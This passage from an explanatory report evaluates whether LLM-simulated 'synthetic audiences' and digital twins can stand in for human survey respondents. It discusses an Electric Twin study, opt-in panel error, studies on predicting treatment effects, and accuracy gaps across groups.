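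The questionnaire covered people's financial outlook, grocery shopping, social media use and views on British military intervention in Ukraine. The polling firm Stack Data Strategy ran the human fieldwork. The researchers set the same recruitment targets for every service, and removed bots, duplicate accounts and people who failed attention checks before weighting the samples.

Lagonsin reports that the services' results still showed statistically significant differences on all seven substantive questions, and Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* puts the gap in voting estimates at 10 to 20 points. River samples were older and had nearly twice as many failed attention checks and duplicate accounts as Prolific and the traditional panels. Prolific's respondents were younger and better educated. No service was best on every measure. Weighting removed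 more than 80 per cent of the differences, so the researchers concluded that the results differed mainly because the services had recruited different kinds of people.

On most questions, the synthetic audience's result fell within the range of the human results. The paper describes it as capturing "central tendencies similar to real respondents", which means it got the typical answer about right. A simulation can match the typical answer and still have too few people with strong views.

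The result is more impressive if the human range was narrow. If seven samples put a party's support between 25 and 45 per cent, forecasts of 27 and 43 would both fall inside the range, despite implying very different election results. Neither press report makes clear whether the 20-point gap, or the range used to judge the synthetic audience, was measured before or after weighting. If weighting cut a 20-point gap by 80 per cent, 4 points would remain, which is about the spread that chance would produce among seven random samples of this size. Falling within a range that narrow on most questions would be a strong result.

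The claim that the synthetic audience fell within the human range on "most questions" also needs a benchmark. If the researchers had added an eighth human sample, no better or worse than the other seven, it would have had a one in eight chance of giving the highest figure on any question and the same chance of giving the lowest. It would therefore have fallen inside the range of the others three times in four, or on about five of the seven questions. A synthetic audience that managed five would have behaved much like another human panel, which is roughly what its makers claim. But a cautious forecast that stays near the middle of what panels usually find would fall inside the range more often than a real panel would. The press reports don't give the number of questions on which the synthetic audience fell inside the range, or how far outside it was on the rest.

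The subjects of the questions also matter. Researchers have asked people about their finances, shopping and social media for years, so there is plenty of material for predicting the answers. The question on Ukraine is closest to what a government would ask, so its result would be more useful to an official than the overall result.

### Whether the panels themselves are right

Even if Electric Twin's results matched online samples perfectly, they might not match the public. Pew Research Center tested how well online samples do this in the United States in 2021, using six samples of about 5,000 adults each. Three came from panels recruited at random from postal addresses and three from opt-in sources. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks from official sources, such as the election count and large federal surveys.

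The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 points on average and the random panels by 2.6. As 1-MAE scores, these are 94.2 and 97.4 per cent. The opt-in panels in Electric Twin's comparison scored 97.5 per cent, about the same as Pew's random panels. British panels may be better than American ones, the questions may have been easier, or the benchmark in Electric Twin's comparison may itself have been made of online surveys.

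Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8 per cent of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in the random panels. Among adults under 30 in the opt-in samples, the figure was 15 per cent, and the average error for that age group was 11.2 points. Slides published by the National Academies (2024) describe this error as "not easily fixed through weighting", because weighting doesn't correct false answers.

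This makes the fall of more than 80 per cent in the July study less reassuring. Weighting brought the services' results closer together, but if all their samples included people who say yes to everything, the results could agree and still be too high. The researchers' attention checks will have removed some of these people. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* found that two simple checks at the start of a survey made answers much more valid without making the sample less representative.

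Some of the "human" answers may also come from chatbots, in which case a simulation would be matching other language models. This seems to be rare so far. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. But it flagged about 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, so a department should know where its comparison sample came from.

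### The reply that surveys have errors too

Muthukrishna and Warner argue that ordinary surveys carry the same errors and people rely on them anyway, which is a good answer to much of this. Warner says the study "isn't about crowning a winner". A department that would otherwise buy a cheap online poll should compare the simulation with that poll, not with an ideal survey it would never have commissioned. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy either. All three of Pew's random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the three opt-in samples came within 1 point.

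But a synthetic audience built from survey data starts with whatever errors that data contains. Suppose an opt-in survey misses true support for a policy by 6 points and a simulation misses the survey by 4.5. The simulation is 1.5 points from the truth if the errors run in opposite directions and 10.5 points away if they run in the same direction. A test against the survey would show an error of 4.5 points in both cases.

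Muthukrishna also argues that synthetic respondents "don't fatigue, don't forget and don't give in to social bias." The model doesn't get tired, but it learned from the answers of people who did, and who may have wanted to look good. If the simulation corrected for these effects, it would do worse on the study's own test.

### "Independent oversight"

Warner said that the study tested the synthetic audience "at real scale, with independent oversight", but he did not name the overseer. His company funded the work, and LSE's page on his co-author, Dr Michael Muthukrishna, lists him as the company's Chief Science Advisor, a post that neuroflash describes as paid. The paper disclosed the funding, the roles and both men's shareholdings, and Muthukrishna points out that studies of this size almost never get academic funding. Neither point makes the study independent, though the disclosures reflect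 well on the authors' openness.

Warner may have had Stack Data Strategy in mind. According to Stack Data Strategy's *Public polling*, the firm belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, and its role gives some assurance that the human data is sound. But Lagonsin credits it only with the human fieldwork, not with checking the synthetic answers or the analysis.

The researchers also pre-registered the study, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. This makes it harder to drop inconvenient questions or choose a flattering measure afterwards, provided somebody outside the company compares the plan with the paper. Pre-registration would help most if the plan required Electric Twin to submit its synthetic answers before the human results came in, but neither press report mentions such a rule.

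When the company raised its $10 million, Cooper promised "more transparent research", Research Live reported. An easy way to keep that promise would be to publish the synthetic and human percentages for every question in this study, before and after weighting. A government analyst could then work out the baselines in a morning.

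## What other researchers' tests show about simulated public opinion

The studies below tested the general method, not Electric Twin's product. They tested it mostly on Americans and with personas the researchers had built themselves, so a company with different data could do better or worse. Two of the testers, Verasight and Prolific, sell access to human respondents. Most of the other studies come from universities.

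### National percentages

Verasight ran four experiments and published the full set in June 2026. In the first, it gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a paragraph describing the demographic traits and party of each of 1,500 real Verasight respondents, and asked how each would answer three questions. The simulation missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about 4 points, but on a question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, it put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't knows". A later experiment used GPT-5.2 on 52 questions, mainly about subjects such as health care, education and technology, and had an average error of 14.5 points.

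For the fourth experiment, Verasight built the strongest system it could. It drew 1,000 people from US census records and used about 15,000 of its own past interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits. It then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to choose each answer. Across 16 questions, the topline error averaged 6.6 points. That equals a 1-MAE score of 93.4 per cent, which a company could advertise.

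The simulation's estimate of Trump's approval, mentioned earlier, was nearly as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people, and so was its estimate of voting intention for Congress. But it was 9.2 points out on deportation and 11 points out on how to trade tax cuts against social spending, a question much like those a finance ministry would ask. Verasight explains that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 per cent of the variation in answers to the approval and voting questions. Answers to questions about heat pumps or parking levies rarely depend so heavily on partisanship.

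Newer models and bigger samples hardly helped. GPT-5.4 did about as well as its smaller version, adding Claude left the error unchanged, and going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding a briefing on current news made most answers worse, because the simulated people all drifted towards the views in it. Telling the model to reason through each persona's politics and circumstances first did help, reducing the error from about 8 points to 6.7.

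Verasight's own method may have caused some of the remaining error. The company attributes 3.6 of the 6.6 points to its estimates of people's politics, which it made before the language model gave any answers. That split is rough because errors from two sources don't simply add up, but a supplier that already knows its respondents' votes and views would avoid much of the error from estimating them. Verasight also told the model that 18 to 35 per cent of people would say "don't know" about obscure policies. If real people said it less often, this instruction made the results worse.

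For its August 2026 study, Prolific surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and then tried to reproduce their answers with AI. Demographic personas did worse than asking a model directly for the percentages. Research Live reports that asking the personas for a probability for each possible answer, instead of a single choice, cut the error by 35 to 48 per cent. No method was as accurate as surveying a second group of people.

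Andrew Gordon, the study's first author, added that the worst method for reproducing the percentages was among the best at picking the most popular answer. A department that only wants to know which of three slogans would be most popular might therefore find a simulation useful even if its percentages are badly wrong.

### Groups within the population

Verasight's error was 6.6 points overall, but 10.4 among independents, 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats. The overall error was smaller because errors in different groups partly cancelled out. If a simulation understates support by 12 points in one party and overstates it by 12 in another of the same size, the total is exactly right. Verasight's simulation showed each party as more evenly split than it was, so an official reading the results would have underestimated how sharply a policy divided the parties.

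The way Verasight built its personas may explain part of this. It estimated party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each based on a person's demographics and location. Some simulated Republicans may therefore have been given a past Democratic vote or liberal views, which would pull the group's answers towards the middle. Race, age and education came straight from the census, and errors by those traits were mostly between 7 and 10 points.

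A persona based on one real respondent's answers wouldn't have this fault, but it can have others. Verasight's first experiment used real respondents whose party affiliation was known, and its errors averaged roughly 15 points among Black and Hispanic people and reached 30 in some small groups. That experiment used an older model and personas with little detail.

### Individuals and the range of opinion

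The 19 studies that Toubia reports are the broadest public test of digital twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the full results. Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in new studies, and 1,784 did. The twins ran on GPT-4.1. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

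Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83 per cent. The twins' 75 per cent accuracy is less impressive given that random answers scored 63 per cent and a model given no information about the person scored 73 per cent. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was only about 0.2.

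A simulation can get a group's percentages right while being poor at predicting its members' views. Suppose that half of 100 people support a road charge, and that a simulation picks 50 of their twins at random as supporters. It gets the total exactly right but is wrong about 50 people on average. That is good enough for a minister who only wants the total. It won't help a minister find out who the opponents are and what might win them over, because on average half of the simulated opponents are twins of people who support the charge.

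In these studies, the twins' average answer also differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking 10 people. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Some errors were systematic. The twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more supportive of regulating fees and surcharges. A health department that tested a new levy on them could overestimate public support for it.

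Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1. Its best correlation was 0.23, with the setting that adds randomness to its answers set to zero. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, found that more detailed personas biased simulated answers in a progressive direction.

People are hard to predict by any method. The researchers also trained a conventional machine-learning model on real answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people's answers, and it needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins, which used none. The twins therefore provide useful information about which people are more likely to support something when there is no time to ask anyone.

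Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report much better results from the German household survey mentioned earlier. They simulated 500 of its participants with three models that anyone can download, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The highest correlation was 0.59, nearly three times the figure in the American studies. Adding more of each person's past answers helped less and less, and the raw list of questions and answers worked better than a written summary.

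Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap. The German test questions came from the same survey used to build the personas, which covers matters such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often makes another easy to guess. The American participants answered questions from entirely new studies, which is closer to the position of a department with a new policy. The German personas also had more answers to draw on, but the American ones already had over 500 each, so the amount of data is probably not the main reason for the gap.

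Much of the early optimism about digital twins came from a 2024 Stanford study in which an AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, twins built from the interviews scored 83 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, against 74 per cent for personas given only demographic facts. The scores are adjusted for how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the twins match about 66 per cent, the twins score 83 per cent. Joon Sung Park, whose team did the work, said in IBM's *Meet your AI twin* that he expected such simulations to support a lot of future policymaking.

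The nine-point gain over demographics is good evidence that long interviews help. Prolific similarly found that interview transcripts halved the loss of variety in its simulation. But Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford data is not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already covered the test questions. The Stanford team also calculated correlations across each person's answers, instead of across people on each question. A twin can do well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements that nearly everybody agrees with.

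### Responses to messages and policies

A department choosing between messages wants to know what each would change. That change is the treatment effect, and predicting it is a different task from predicting the level of support. In this invented example, researchers show a message about a road charge to half of the respondents:

| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Treatment effect |
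|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 40% | 43% | +3 points |
| Simulation A | 50% | 53% | +3 points |
| Simulation B | 41% | 41% | 0 points |

Simulation B is within 2 points of both real percentages, so it would do very well in an ordinary accuracy test, but it would lead the department to drop a message that works. Simulation A predicts the message's effect exactly, even though its percentages are far from the real ones.

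Early results on predicting treatment effects were encouraging. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, which contained 476 treatment effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results came out after the model's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from its training data.

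A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but its estimates of their size can still be wrong. Bickley, commenting on the version that *Nature* later published, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. An official could use such predictions to choose which messages to test on people, but not to decide whether a campaign would change enough minds to justify its cost. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

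*The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A message that works on renters but not on homeowners would be an interaction, and finding such messages is a large part of the appeal of testing on a synthetic population.

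Suppliers usually check their simulations against levels of opinion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether passing such checks means a simulation can also estimate treatment effects. They used small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate messages and exercises. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as two standard regression methods did, but their errors on treatment effects were around 9 points, against just over 4 for the regressions.

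Li and Ji tuned their simulation, as a supplier might, by choosing the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. This increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine comparisons. Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10). Electric Twin's published 1-MAE score measures accuracy on levels of opinion, so on this evidence it gives little reason to trust the system's predictions of how a message would change opinion.

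Larger models might have done better, and the regressions had the advantage of learning from human answers in the same experiment, which a department with a new message wouldn't have. Prompting the models to reason from a psychological theory cut the error on effects to between 5 and 6 points. Extra training may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the better of two such models matched human answers in unseen studies about 13 per cent more closely than GPT-4o did. But this is again a gain in realism, which Li and Ji found to be a poor guide to effects.

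The best recent results come from asking models to forecast a study's effects directly, without simulating any people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) did this by giving models the published plans of economics studies, almost all of them randomised trials. She counted only results released after each model's training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which is under 3 percentage points for a yes/no question on which people split evenly.

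Many treatment effects are small, so a forecaster could score well by always predicting no effect. Astra did better, with a mean squared error of 0.021, against 0.040 for that approach and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Newer models helped, since GPT-5.1 scored 0.030 on the same papers. The models also gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

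Vivalt's sample included studies of school phone bans and of limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, which are much closer to a government department's work than most survey experiments are. A few papers accounted for much of the error, so an official would still need to look at the range as well as the central forecast. But a supplier of synthetic populations should now have to show that its simulated people predict effects better than asking a good model directly.

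### Behaviour in a pandemic

Warner's argument about Covid concerns what people would have done, and Li and Ji's simulations did worst on behaviour. The simulations' errors on individual answers were about 15 to 18 points for beliefs and policy support, but more than 40 for environmental action. In the human data, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action (0.11). With an ordinary prompt, the correlation in one of the models was 0.39, so its simulated people acted more consistently with their opinions than real people did. A simulation of lockdown with the same fault would overestimate compliance among people who approved of the rules.

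A January 2026 simulation of the pandemic had more success. In *LLM-Powered Social Digital Twins*, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) gave each simulated person demographic and psychological traits and asked a language model how likely that person was to behave in various ways under a given policy. They then calibrated the totals against real data. Over a period not used for calibration, the simulation's error across six kinds of behaviour was 20.7 per cent lower than that of gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method.

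This supports a modest version of Warner's claim, that a simulation may improve a government's forecasts once the government has data on how people are behaving. It doesn't show that advisers could have predicted the response to the first lockdown, because Gupta and Sheikh needed Covid data for the calibration, and today's language models were trained on years of writing about what people did. Testing a model trained only on text from before 2020 would be fairer.

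For untried policies, Gupta and Sheikh checked that predicted behaviour moved steadily in one direction as the policy changed and stayed within possible limits. A simulation could pass that check and still be very wrong about how many people would obey something like the Rule of Six.

### Other countries and under-represented groups

Most of these tests used Americans, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about Americans. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025), a study in the LSE's research archive, compared GPT-4's simulated respondents with real people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Average answers were reasonably close in all three countries, but the correlations between human and simulated answers tended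 to be weaker in the two Gulf states.

In all three countries, the simulated people were more progressive than the real ones and knew more about money, although this bias was smaller in the Gulf. A newer model than GPT-4 may know those countries better. However, predictions of field experiments show a similar weakness. In a test described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78 per cent of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and studies in non-Western settings.

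Britain is about as WEIRD as the United States, so a British department should worry more about differences in accuracy between groups within Britain. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Bickley reports that accuracy was higher in some cases for white and Republican samples in the American survey experiments.

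People with low incomes are also the people most affected by benefit and housing policies. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions, including some about fees and surcharges, when the real participants did not. If a department tested a complicated benefit form on a simulated public like that, the form could seem easier than real applicants would find it.
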